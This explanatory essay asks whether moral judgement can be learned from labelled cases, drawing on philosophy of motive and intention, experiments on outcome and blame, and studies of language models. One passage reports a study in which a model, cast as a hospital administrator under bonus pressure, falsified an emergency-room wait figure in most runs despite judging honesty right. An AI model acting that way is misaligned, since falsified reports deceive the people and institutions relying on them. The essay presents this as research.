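# Can moral judgement be learned from examples, and what does judging motives require?

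## What would it mean to learn moral judgement from examples?

Moral judgement is the ability to tell whether an act is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. People learn much of it from cases, such as stories, court decisions, family quarrels, and things they did and regretted. In recent years researchers have also trained computer systems on large collections of written moral cases, most of them labelled with a human verdict, and tested the systems on new cases. Such experiments can partly address the old philosophical question of whether judged cases can give a learner sound judgement or only teach it what people tend to say.

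The question is hardest when what a person wanted differs from what resulted, because a learner then has to know which of the two the verdict depends on.

### A doctor reports a colleague

A doctor notices that a colleague seems to be billing an insurer for treatments his patients never had, and she reports him to the hospital. He may be guilty, in which case the report stops a fraud. Or the records may be misleading, and the investigation ends an innocent man's career. Her motive can vary too. She may report him because fraud is wrong and somebody has to report it, or because she has loathed him for years and is glad of the chance.

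The *outcome* is what the report brings about, whether or not the doctor wanted or expected it. Her *intention* is what she aims to do or bring about, as an end or as a means, which here is to have the billing investigated. Her *motive* is why she has that aim. The border between intention and motive is not sharp, since one could fairly call the spiteful doctor's desire to see her colleague ruined a further intention. *The Unity of Motive* (Guver, 2024) helps by identifying motives with "focal desires", the desires whose satisfaction marks the action as complete. The dutiful doctor's action is complete when the false billing stops, and the spiteful doctor's when her colleague is disgraced.

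All this assumes that she believes him guilty. A doctor who knew the bills were honest would be trying to get an innocent man punished, which is a different intention and not just a worse motive. Belief also mattered in *Mooney v. Fife* (2024), a real dispute over suspected billing fraud. To decide whether the law protected an employee who had raised concerns, the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, asked whether he believed that his company was possibly defrauding the government and whether that belief was objectively reasonable.

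The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used a broader definition of intention in *The Methods of Ethics*. He counted every consequence the agent foresees as certain or probable, wanted or not, because he thought people can't escape responsibility for a harm they foresaw by saying they didn't want it. By his definition, even the dutiful doctor intends her colleague's disgrace if she foresees it. The narrower definition, which covers only what she is aiming at, makes the disgrace a side effect and is easier to use for sorting cases. Under either definition, a person can have a good motive and a wrong intention, as in Sidgwick's example of a man who commits perjury to save a parent's life.

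Crossing the two motives with the two outcomes gives four combinations:

| | The report stops a fraud | The report ruins an innocent colleague |
|---|---|---|
| **She reports from duty** | Good motive, good outcome | Good motive, bad outcome (mismatched) |
| **She reports from spite** | Bad motive, good outcome (mismatched) | Bad motive, bad outcome |

Motive and outcome conflict in the cases of the dutiful doctor who ruins an innocent man and the spiteful doctor who stops a fraud. In the other two cases, motive and outcome are both good or both bad, so a judge who considered only one of them would rarely get the wrong answer.

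Jeremy Bentham describes a case similar to the spiteful doctor's in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A thief steals a little money from a man, who prosecutes him out of resentment and gets him lawfully hanged. Bentham expected the prosecutor's friends to call his motive just resentment and his enemies to call it malice. Philosophers still disagree about whether malice could make such a prosecution wrong or would only reflect badly on the prosecutor.

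### What a machine learner works from

Google's introductory course on machine learning uses a spam filter to explain the basic terms. An *example* is one instance of data, such as an email. Its *features* are the information the system takes as input, such as the words of the message, the sender's address and the time of day. The *label* is the answer that goes with the example, in this case "spam" or "not spam". In a moral data set, the example might be a paragraph about the doctor, and the label might be a verdict supplied by a person, such as "wrong" or "acceptable".

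During training, the system produces an answer, and a procedure compares it with the label and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that the next answer is more likely to match. This repeats thousands or millions of times. Nobody writes in a rule about spite, so if the system comes to treat spite as relevant, it is because doing so helped it reproduce the labels.

*Generalisation* is how well the learner does on cases it did not see in training. These are usually new cases of the same kind as the training examples, though cases of an unfamiliar kind are a harder test. The usual measure is accuracy, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as correct predictions divided by all predictions, so 40 right and 10 wrong gives 80%. For a moral data set, "correct" means only that the prediction matches the label.

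A *language model* is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. No one has to label its examples, because the next word of the text is already the answer. The training text includes many moral cases, found in novels, advice columns and court reports. Developers then usually train the model further to act as an assistant. Further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples is called *fine-tuning*, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to teaching a student through practice and feedback. The comparison describes the procedure fairly, but it leaves open exactly what the model has learned, as it does with students.

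### Recorded cases and lived ones

Someone has already chosen the details in a written case, whether a person or a machine is learning from it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in a typical test case. The writer keeps the details whose moral importance is plain and leaves out irrelevant ones, such as the weather and the furniture. Verbs like "steal" and "lie" make it clear what is at stake. The story ends with an explicit question, and readers assume, as they do in conversation, that every detail mentioned matters.

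A doctor on a ward gets none of this help. She comes across the odd billing codes in the middle of a shift, among many other things, and no one has told her that there is a decision to make. She also has to act before she can know the outcome, which the written version often gives in its last line.

Written cases differ from lived ones most in how they present motive. A record may state it ("she reported him out of spite"), imply it (he had just got the post she wanted), or leave it out. This affects how both people and language models interpret the case. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found that a language model attributed almost no malice to a doctor who made a report to the hospital or the authorities, but attributed more when the text stated a wish to harm or hinted at a grudge.

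A stated motive is still somebody's opinion. Bentham imagined a citizen who catches a statesman taking bribes and prosecutes him out of regard for the public interest. People who accept that account call the motive public spirit, while the statesman's friends call it party enmity. Bentham also complained that language has few neutral names for motives. "Avarice" and "lust" imply condemnation, while "piety" and "honour" imply praise. In his view, calling lust a bad motive is only a statement about the word, because people use the word only when the desire does harm. His larger conclusion, that no sort of motive is bad in itself, is contentious, but his point about vocabulary matters for learning from records. If a record describes the doctor as acting "out of malice", a learner can reach a verdict from that word without weighing anything else in the story.

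In life nobody names the motive for us, and the agent may not be sure of it herself. Sidgwick thought that when two motives prompt exactly the same act, a person cannot act from one and shut out the other. But she can refuse the details that only the worse motive would suggest, such as taking unfair advantage or adding a needless insult. An onlooker must also rely mostly on those details to judge her motive. A report timed to spoil the colleague's promotion suggests a different motive from one made the same afternoon, though neither timing proves what the motive was.

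### Four things a learner might acquire

"Learning moral judgement" can mean at least four things: matching people's verdicts, giving sound reasons, noticing what matters in a situation where no one has already picked out the relevant facts, and acting well. A learner who succeeds at one may not succeed at the next.

Matching verdicts is the easiest to measure, but Kilov and colleagues use an analogy to explain why it isn't enough. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would model people very well but be bad at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

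Giving sound reasons takes more than matching people's verdicts, because a model can match them while reading the case differently. Wu and Dreher (2026) report in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* that five language models ranked a whistleblowing doctor's character much as people did but credited the doctor with different motives. *MoReBench* (2025) grades reasons separately, using criteria written for each case. A good answer identifies the main considerations and the conflicts between them, and makes no unwarranted assumptions, including about other people's motivations. If the record doesn't say why the doctor reported, an answer that silently assumes the doctor acted from duty should lose marks, but one that explicitly works through both possibilities should not. Even a model that gives well-made reasons may be imitating the surface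 of moral reasoning with no stable commitments underneath. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", a name it takes from earlier work by Haas and colleagues.

In life, people notice what matters morally before they reason about it, but tests often leave this step out. In the first of two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, six language models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about twelve published scenarios, and other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the humans at identifying the morally important features, and none did worse. The second experiment used twelve unpublished scenarios, with the loaded wording removed and the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did worse than the humans on these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped furthest. The estimates imply that a judge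 would prefer its answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% in the second.

That is a modest fall, and it comes from comparing models from 2024 and early 2025 with human answers that the researchers had hand-picked as the best available, so it doesn't settle how current systems would perform. Still, the same models did not differ detectably from people in the reasons they gave or the conclusions they drew. They were weaker only at finding and weighing the facts that the reasons should be about. Better tests are also hard to build. *Position* (2026) points out that there is no general method for identifying morally relevant features, so a benchmark covers only those that its designers foresaw.

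Acting well is a further step. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave small open models situations like that of Dana, a hospital administrator. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, the hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, consistently chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the bonus and the threatened job from the story, false entries were no longer the majority.

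Across the scenarios that passed screening, this model acted against its own judgement about one time in five. Haste may explain part of this gap, because the model reasoned before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, and letting it think about the stakes first narrowed the gap. But removing the pressure without changing the format also narrowed it, so haste can't be the whole explanation. The test detected a gap in two of five models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing grows sharply once models operate as autonomous agents.

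"Acting well" can mean doing the right thing or doing it for moral reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. By that standard, the spiteful doctor who stops a fraud has shown little moral agency, even if the result is welcome, and a machine that reliably did the right thing would raise the same doubt.

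### Agreeing with people and being correct

The results so far all measure some kind of agreement, and it matters what the learner is agreeing with. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six language models three questions about someone who witnesses a crime: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? The models nearly always answered that reporting is right. They predicted that people report far less often, especially when the culprit is a friend or relative, but their answers about themselves stayed close to what they had called right. A learner can therefore match what people approve of without matching what they do, or the reverse. People also differ in what they approve of. Bentham noted that holding a cow by the tail while dying, to win divine favour, would look contemptible on the Thames and meritorious on the Ganges.

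Whether a verdict is correct is a separate and disputed question. In arithmetic, a proof can show that the majority is wrong. Some philosophers think there are also moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes, while others think that there are no such facts, or that moral truth depends in some way on human attitudes. This dispute leaves the mathematical analogy incomplete, because the analogy assumes that there is a right answer that most people could get wrong.

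It is not clear that experts would provide a better baseline. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, laypeople rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than those of ordinary people, though they may not have recognised a better answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes looking instead for structural conditions that any competent judge would meet, without using a human baseline. A learner could presumably meet those conditions and still judge badly, as a thoroughly consistent person can.

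If most people blamed the dutiful doctor because an innocent man lost his career, a system trained on their verdicts would learn to blame her too, and its accuracy would be excellent. Someone who thinks she did nothing wrong would say the system had learned a common mistake, and no accuracy score could show whether she was to blame.

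## Does a bad motive make an act wrong, or only the person worse?

Suppose the spiteful doctor's report stopped a real fraud, and she enjoyed watching her colleague be investigated. Someone who disapproves might mean that she should not have reported him, which is a claim about *permissibility*, or whether a person may do the act at all. Or they might mean that she was right to report him but did it for an ugly reason. In that case they are denying her *moral worth*, the credit an agent earns for doing the right thing for the right reasons.

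Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, finds common sense divided over a similar pair of cases. Jane and Anita each tell the police where a fugitive is hiding, Jane for revenge and Anita out of public spirit. Some people think Jane acts wrongly and Anita rightly. Yet people also talk of "doing the right thing for the wrong reason", which makes sense only if an act done for a bad reason can still be right.

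### Right acts done for poor reasons

The best-known example comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because honesty is good for trade. Kant thinks the shopkeeper acts as duty requires but that his honesty has no moral worth. Velleman, a present-day philosopher, contrasts a shopkeeper of this kind with one who would like to short-change his customers and refrains only because it is wrong. On Kant's account, only the second shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth.

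Part of Kant's reason is that self-interest agrees with duty only by luck. The shopkeeper would presumably cheat a tourist who was never coming back, if nobody else could find out. But Kant doesn't accuse him of doing wrong, and set aside acts contrary to duty before discussing him. The commentary *About the Groundwork* calls moral worth a "moral ornament" because Kant expects people to do their duty, and any praise for the motive is an extra.

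Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), made a similar distinction for different reasons. A man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. In Mill's view, the motive affects the worth of the agent but not the morality of the act. The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him, and Davies questioned whether that rescue was morally right.

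In a footnote to a later edition, Mill answered that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant's act differs from an ordinary rescuer's because the rescue is only the first step of something far worse than letting the man drown. For Mill, the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, meaning what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it, and it affects the morality of the act only if it changes the act itself.

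This reply works because the tyrant plans a further act. The spiteful doctor plans none, because the report alone will ruin her colleague, and the dutiful doctor would file the same report. Mill would presumably count the spiteful doctor's hatred as a motive and call her act right. If she also planned to plant false invoices, her act would be a different one.

It is less clear why a utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, should draw this distinction. Ridge points out in *Mill's Intentions and Motives* that one might expect utilitarians to treat motive and intention alike, since either can influence the consequences. Sverdlik suggests an argument on Mill's behalf. A motive is one of the causes of an act, so it is already past when the act has its consequences, and it can't change which option would turn out best. The argument assumes that an act has the same consequences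 whatever the motive, and Sverdlik goes on to reject it.

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who was not a utilitarian, marks the separation with two terms in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He calls the thing done an "act", which is right or wrong, and the doing of it from a certain motive an "action", which is morally good or bad. So the spiteful doctor does a right act, but her doing it from spite is a morally bad action. Crisp's *The Right and the Morally Good* comments paragraph by paragraph on the chapter where Ross draws this distinction.

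Ross had two main arguments that duty never includes a motive. One is that people can't have a duty to do what they are unable to do, and nobody can produce a motive in herself at a moment's notice. The doctor can choose to report her colleague but not to stop hating him that afternoon. Crisp replies that this covers only people who lack the good motive, and that someone who has both motives might still have a duty to act from the better one. Ross considers this case in a later lecture, *The General Nature of What Is Right*, and says that such a person should certainly do what the better motive would lead her to do, but that it is her duty because of its effect on other people.

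The other argument is a regress. Suppose my duty is to do A from a sense of duty, that is, from the sense that it is my duty to do A. The thought that moves me is then that my duty is simply to do A, which is false on this theory. If I correct the thought by adding the motive, the corrected thought still contains the phrase "my duty to do A", which needs the same correction, and so on without end. Crisp doubts that there is any contradiction, because the thought that moves a person need not state her whole duty. It may be my duty to help others out of concern for them, without my having a duty to think about that duty while I help.

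I think the first argument is better, although it shows only that a person can't be required to produce a missing motive on the spot. Ross also thought that checking her motives can help a person notice that she has talked herself into something, even though it can't settle what her duty is. A doctor who notices that she loathes her colleague has a good reason to go through the billing records again before she reports him.

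### The two bombers

The doctrine of double effect gives intention a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he doesn't intend the death. In a standard modern version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
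- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to break the enemy's will. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. The same number die in each case, with equal certainty. According to the doctrine of double effect, the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly, but the terror bomber is not.

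Both pilots may have the same motive, winning a just war, so the case tests intention. The terror bomber may even hate what he is doing. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* defends the distinction on the ground that the terror bomber both seeks and causes the deaths, while the tactical bomber only causes them.

The doctrine doesn't excuse every harm that an agent merely foresees. The tactical bomber still needs a target important enough to justify the deaths, and most versions of the doctrine also require him to keep them to a minimum. A harder difficulty is the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If he can say that he intends the appearance and merely foresees the deaths, the doctrine condemns nobody. Its defenders have not agreed on a principled way to rule this out.

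Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, thinks it is a mistake to make an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intention. If a pilot asked whether he may bomb a place that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, it would be very odd to reply that it depends on which of the two he would be aiming to destroy. He wants to know about the factory, the children and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his intentions.

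Her other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her, because she needs it to live. Alfred is gravely at fault if he gives it to her in order to kill her, but Thomson holds that fault and wrongness can each occur without the other. She concludes that a person's intention in doing something is irrelevant to whether he may do it.

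If so, something else must explain why terror bombing seems wrong. T. M. Scanlon offers one explanation in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He assumes that an attack in war that kills civilians needs a military objective to justify it. Demoralising the public is not such an objective, so the terror raid is unjustified, whatever is in the pilot's mind. A raid that destroys a factory and also demoralises the country is permissible only if destroying the factory would have justified it alone.

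Scanlon also tries to explain why intention seems to matter. People use moral principles beforehand to decide what to do, and afterwards to criticise how someone decided. Suppose I break a promise for money. Looking back, you can fairly say that I was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But the act was wrong because I had promised. My greed was a fault in my reasoning, and it is easy to mistake that fault for the reason against the act.

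Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes matter to whether an act is wrong. If I tell a friend my plans for an election that she secretly means to enter, she does wrong by letting me go on talking, because I am speaking on a false assumption about her intention. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) develops this into a general view, which Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010) examines. One example is a gangster who pays for a restaurant meal only to show off. He acts permissibly, since all he has to do is pay, but he shows the owner no respect.

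### What the defenders say

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) defends the relevance of intention, though he thinks these arguments have probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers. He replies to Thomson's pilot example that nobody has to inspect his own intentions to find out what is permissible. A conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he has decided what he may do. A pilot who has already decided to kill the children as a means of terror can be told that he must not drop the bombs for that reason.

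McMahan also shows that Alfred is a poor test case. Suppose a loving husband has good grounds for believing that the same bottle contains poison. Since it is really a cure, Thomson would have to say that the husband too may give it to his wife. Most philosophers would distinguish what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given his evidence or his beliefs. Alfred's false belief therefore complicates the example even apart from his bad intention.

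Scanlon also argues, much as Ross does, that permissibility concerns options an agent can choose between, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. McMahan answers with a man who could save a stranger by making a trivial sacrifice, has nothing to gain by it, and doesn't care about her. Her need is the only reason he has to save her, and he can't simply choose to see it as a reason. If permissibility covered only what he could choose in that sense, he would be permitted to let her die. I find this persuasive against the argument as McMahan reads it, though he admits he may have misread part of it.

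McMahan doesn't require people to act for the best reason, only to avoid wrongful ones, so Kant's shopkeeper may be honest for profit. He also doesn't think that a wrongful intention gives others much reason to interfere. Suppose a commander has to destroy a target important enough to justify the deaths of children in the hospital next to it. He can send a pilot who has the right intention but would probably miss, or an excellent shot who would be bombing only to kill the children and spread terror. McMahan thinks that the second pilot would act impermissibly but that the commander may still send him.

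These replies mostly concern intention. Sverdlik makes the case for motive in the 2011 book *Motive and Rightness*, reviewed by Pendergraft, arguing that changing the motive can sometimes turn a permissible act into a wrong one. In one of Sverdlik's examples, people may ordinarily decline a handshake, but refusing one out of racism seems wrong.

Sverdlik's explanation is consequentialist, which is surprising given what Mill said. A motive can change how a person does something and how other people respond to it, and those differences can make the results worse. A revenge killing, for instance, generally has different effects from a killing for money. Sverdlik accepts that, by this explanation, the refusal would be permissible if nobody could ever detect the racist motive. Pendergraft finds that odd, and so do I, because the cases that make the view attractive don't seem to depend on anyone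 finding out.

van Zyl (2010), in *Motive and right action*, goes through cases of this kind and argues that each has another explanation. Perhaps a racist refusal is wrong because it is an insult, for example, and the motive is only what makes it one. But that reply may concede a good deal. Lillehammer describes someone who reveals an embarrassing truth about you in front of your friends, purely to humiliate you. The aim is part of what kind of act it is. Once we know that it was a deliberate humiliation, we don't need a deeper fact to explain why it was wrong.

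These views give little support to the idea that the spiteful doctor should have kept quiet about a real fraud. Mill, Ross, Thomson and Scanlon would presumably all let her report it. McMahan could object only if wanting a guilty man disgraced is a wrongful aim, and Sverdlik only if her spite made the results worse, perhaps by making staff distrust later reports. Even then, she could have a duty to report him and do wrong only in how or why she did it.

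### What would have earned her credit?

Denying the spiteful doctor credit is easier than saying which motive would have earned it. Kant's answer is duty. He describes a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy, and calls this amiable but without moral worth. Many readers find that harsh. Barbara Herman defended the thought behind it in 1981 with the example of a sympathetic person who sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night, at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy would lead this person to help, even though the stranger is stealing a painting.

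Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, divide recent views of moral worth into two camps. In one, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right. In the other, she must do it because of the features that make it right, such as the harm it prevents.

Nomy Arpaly's work in the early 2000s made the second view prominent, with Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn as her main example. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and that he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's personhood, which is what makes helping him right. Julia Markovits's 2010 version of the idea is that an act has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that justify it. On this view Huck can deserve credit without knowing that he is acting rightly, and a reader who accepted his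 stated opinion of the act would misjudge him.

Paulina Sliwa and others object that this makes doing right too much a matter of luck. Huck's sympathy happened to lead him to the right act, while the museum helper's sympathy led to a wrong one. Sliwa requires the agent to know that the act is right and to care about that. Markovits anticipated part of the worry. A man devoted to his dog might risk his life to save strangers, although he would have left them if the dog had needed him. We may think less of him for that, but he still saved these people for a good reason.

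A doctor who reports fraud only because "it is the right thing to do", with no concern for anyone the fraud hurts, also seems to be missing something. Tal and Tierney argue, partly from the discredit people earn for wrong acts, that more than one kind of motivation can matter. That seems plausible for credit too, in which case the doctor could earn it either by caring about the fraud's victims or by caring about doing right.

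### Two careless drivers

Two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs into the road in front of one of them, who can't stop in time and kills her. The other gets home safely. The two drivers are equally careless, but most people would blame the first more, and courts would usually punish him more severely.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this a central problem in a pair of papers called "Moral Luck", first published in 1976. Nagel started from the seemingly obvious principle that people can be morally judged only for what they control. The drivers controlled their carelessness but had no control over the child, so the principle requires blaming them equally. Nagel saw that people also have little control over their temperament or the situations that test them, so excluding everything that depends on luck may leave nobody to judge. A man who became a concentration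 camp officer, for example, might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power.

Williams was more interested in the agent's point of view. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. The idea also fits the dutiful doctor whose careful report ended an innocent man's career. She has done nothing blameworthy, but unlike a colleague who only watched, she has reason to apologise to him and help repair the damage.

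One common response is that a bad outcome is evidence of carelessness. In real life we rarely know how careless someone was, and a death suggests that they were very careless. This can explain some of our habits of blame, but not the imagined case, where we know that the drivers were equally careless. Michael Zimmerman argues instead that the first driver is to blame for more things, since he is to blame for a death, but is no more blameworthy than the other driver. I think this is the best way to keep both intuitions, though it leaves open how much harsher our treatment of him should be. Experiments can test how far ordinary people's judgements follow outcomes.

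### What would the label "wrong" teach?

A learner trained on verdicts needs to know which of these questions the verdict answers. The two mismatched cases give different answers depending on what someone asks, even if we adopt the less demanding view of credit and set the minority positions aside:

| Question | Spiteful doctor, guilty colleague | Dutiful doctor, innocent colleague |
|---|---|---|
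| May she report him? | Yes | Yes on her evidence, no given the facts |
| Is she to blame? | Perhaps for her spite, not for reporting | No, if she checked carefully |
| Does she earn credit? | No | Yes, if her evidence settles what was right |
| What does it suggest about her character? | Malice | Conscientiousness |

Suppose the training set contains only the labels "right" and "wrong". One person labels the spiteful doctor's report "wrong" because she is malicious, and another labels it "right" because it stopped a fraud. They may agree about everything in the table but have answered different questions. A third may label it "wrong" because he thinks her spite made the report impermissible. The learner receives the same label from the first and the third, and the label alone does not show that they disagree.

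More labels of the same kind would not solve this, because they would only show how often people give each answer. Asking separately about permissibility, blame, credit and character would help, but the terms would still need defining. For example, the people supplying the labels would have to know whether "permissible" refers to the facts or to the agent's evidence.

The difference matters when people act on the verdicts. A hospital might use a system trained this way to screen complaints about its staff. If the system learned "wrong" from people who were judging the complainant's character, it could reject a true report of fraud because the doctor who made it was spiteful.

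## How much do people's own judgements depend on motive?

The judgements in a moral data set usually come from ordinary people, so a learner can pick up only the weight those people give to motive. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by giving people short stories that differ in one detail and comparing their ratings. Most of the stories vary what a character believed and wanted to bring about, which is closer to intention than to motive, and fewer vary why the character wanted it.

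### Jenny and the hot metal

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) varied belief, desire and consequence independently. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner's hand, or thinks it won't. She either wants to burn her partner or only wants to weld. Her partner either gets burnt or happens to let go in time. That makes eight versions, and Cushman wrote seven other stories, each with eight versions made the same way. Each participant read one version of each story and answered the same question about all of them, and 160 people answered each question.

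The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained. The rest came from combinations of factors and from chance.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People's judgements of wrongness and permissibility hardly depended on whether anyone got hurt, while their judgements of blame and punishment depended on it a good deal. The percentages also depend on the stories. If Jenny's partner had died, the consequence might have explained more.

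Belief mattered more than desire for every question. Participants thought it worse for Jenny to weld when she expected to burn someone but didn't want to than when she wanted to burn someone but didn't expect it to happen. This is close to Sidgwick's view that people are responsible for the harms they foresee. The experiment doesn't test the doctrine of double effect, because nothing in the story is important enough to justify a burnt hand. It also doesn't test motive in the full sense, because the story gives no reason for Jenny to want the burn, such as jealousy, revenge or cruelty for fun.

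Cushman explains the results by proposing two processes of judgement. People either start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, or start from an action and ask what the agent believed and wanted. Judgements of wrongness and permissibility depend mainly on the agent's state of mind, while judgements of blame and punishment involve both processes.

This account oddly predicts that people will judge someone who tries and fails to cause a harm less harshly if the harm happens anyway through some other cause than if it doesn't happen at all, because the search for a cause leads away from the person who tried. Cushman tested this with a story about Brown, a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, falsely believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is fine. In the other he dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts, which he is allergic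 to.

Brown does the same thing for the same reason in both versions. Yet 34.5% of participants gave him no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when the rival was fine. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%. Among those who did punish Brown, sentences did not differ detectably between the two versions. Cushman calls this "blame blocking", and it is hard to explain if people combine cause and intention before they reach any verdict. The prison experiment used only one pair of stories, but the welding story gave a similar result for blame and punishment when the partner let go of Jenny's metal and then got burnt by another piece.

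### Does the outcome matter, or the carelessness?

The story in which Jenny accidentally burns her partner doesn't mention whether she took any precautions. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) suggest that readers assume she was careless, perhaps because she could have asked her partner to wear gloves, and that they assume this more readily when somebody gets hurt. If so, people who seem to blame Jenny for bad luck are mostly blaming her for negligence, a failure to take proper care.

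In one study, 300 participants judged Peter Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs and attacks a shadow in his daughter's bedroom, killing a man called Drake. In one version Drake is a burglar, and in the other he is the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess has never met. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave Garmess about two points more punishment for killing the boyfriend. They also rated him more negligent, although he had done the same thing in both versions. When the researchers controlled for the ratings of negligence and intention, the gap in punishment shrank to about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

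Killing a burglar is hardly a good outcome, so the second experiment sharpened the contrast by having the burglar run off unhurt. In some versions Garmess had no weapon and only called out, which startled Drake and made him fall down the stairs. When Garmess was unarmed, the outcome made no detectable difference to punishment, blame or wrongness. When he had a bat or a gun, participants usually punished him heavily only if they thought he was negligent and the boyfriend had died. More than half of the outcome's effect on punishment remained after the researchers allowed for negligence, causal responsibility and intention.

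*They should have known better* (Nobes and Martin, 2022) found the same pattern with a careless driver. She drives through a pile of leaves that hides either sticks or two children. Nobes and colleagues report that about 3% of participants would have jailed her for running over the sticks and about 80% for running over the children.

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people judge an unlucky person more harshly than a lucky one when they can compare the two. Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old standing beside the bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, and Beth's is still standing there when she gets back. People who read only Anna's story judged her more harshly than people who read only Beth's story judged Beth. But the vast majority of people who read both stories thought the mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally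 wrong.

Kneer and Machery attribute the difference between the separate groups to hindsight. Once a child has drowned, leaving him alone looks more dangerous, so Anna seems more negligent. They point out that criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk at the time of the act. By that standard, the drowning does not make Anna more negligent than Beth.

The psychologist Mark Alicke has proposed the reverse order: people condemn Garmess because of the death, then call him negligent to justify condemning him. The statistics cannot settle which order is right, because they show only that the ratings are correlated. Nobes and colleagues reply that changing the weapon changed the verdicts. This shows that carelessness matters, but it doesn't prove that carelessness explains the effect of the outcome. Their better evidence is that the outcome made no detectable difference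 when Garmess was unarmed, which Alicke's account does not predict.

Both accounts are compatible with judgements of punishment depending partly on outcomes and judgements of wrongness mostly not. They differ on blame, which depended partly on outcomes in Cushman's experiments but mostly didn't in the later ones. If the negligence account is right, people should mostly stop blaming the dutiful doctor whose report ruins an innocent man once they learn how carefully she checked the bills. If Cushman is right, they should still blame her somewhat because she caused the harm.

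### How children learn to excuse accidents

Jean Piaget reported in 1932 that young children think it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose, and that older children think the opposite. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, studied the change in 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In one pair, a boy throws a ball towards the bin where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror, and another boy throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the bin. The children then said whether each boy was naughty and whether he should be punished.

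The boy who aims at the mirror is a minor case in which intent and outcome don't match, since he meant to break something but ended up putting the ball away. Across the age range, condemnation of failed attempts like this rose by about 20 percentage points, while condemnation of accidents fell by about 40.

The effect of age depended on the order of the stories. In the first story they heard, older children excused accidents much more often than younger ones, but age made no difference to how they judged failed attempts. In the second, age affected only judgements of failed attempts. Cushman and colleagues put more trust in the first answers, because no earlier story could have influenced them. Going by those answers, the well-known shift from judging by outcome to judging by intention is mainly a matter of learning to excuse accidents. Even four-year-olds took some account of what a child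 meant to do.

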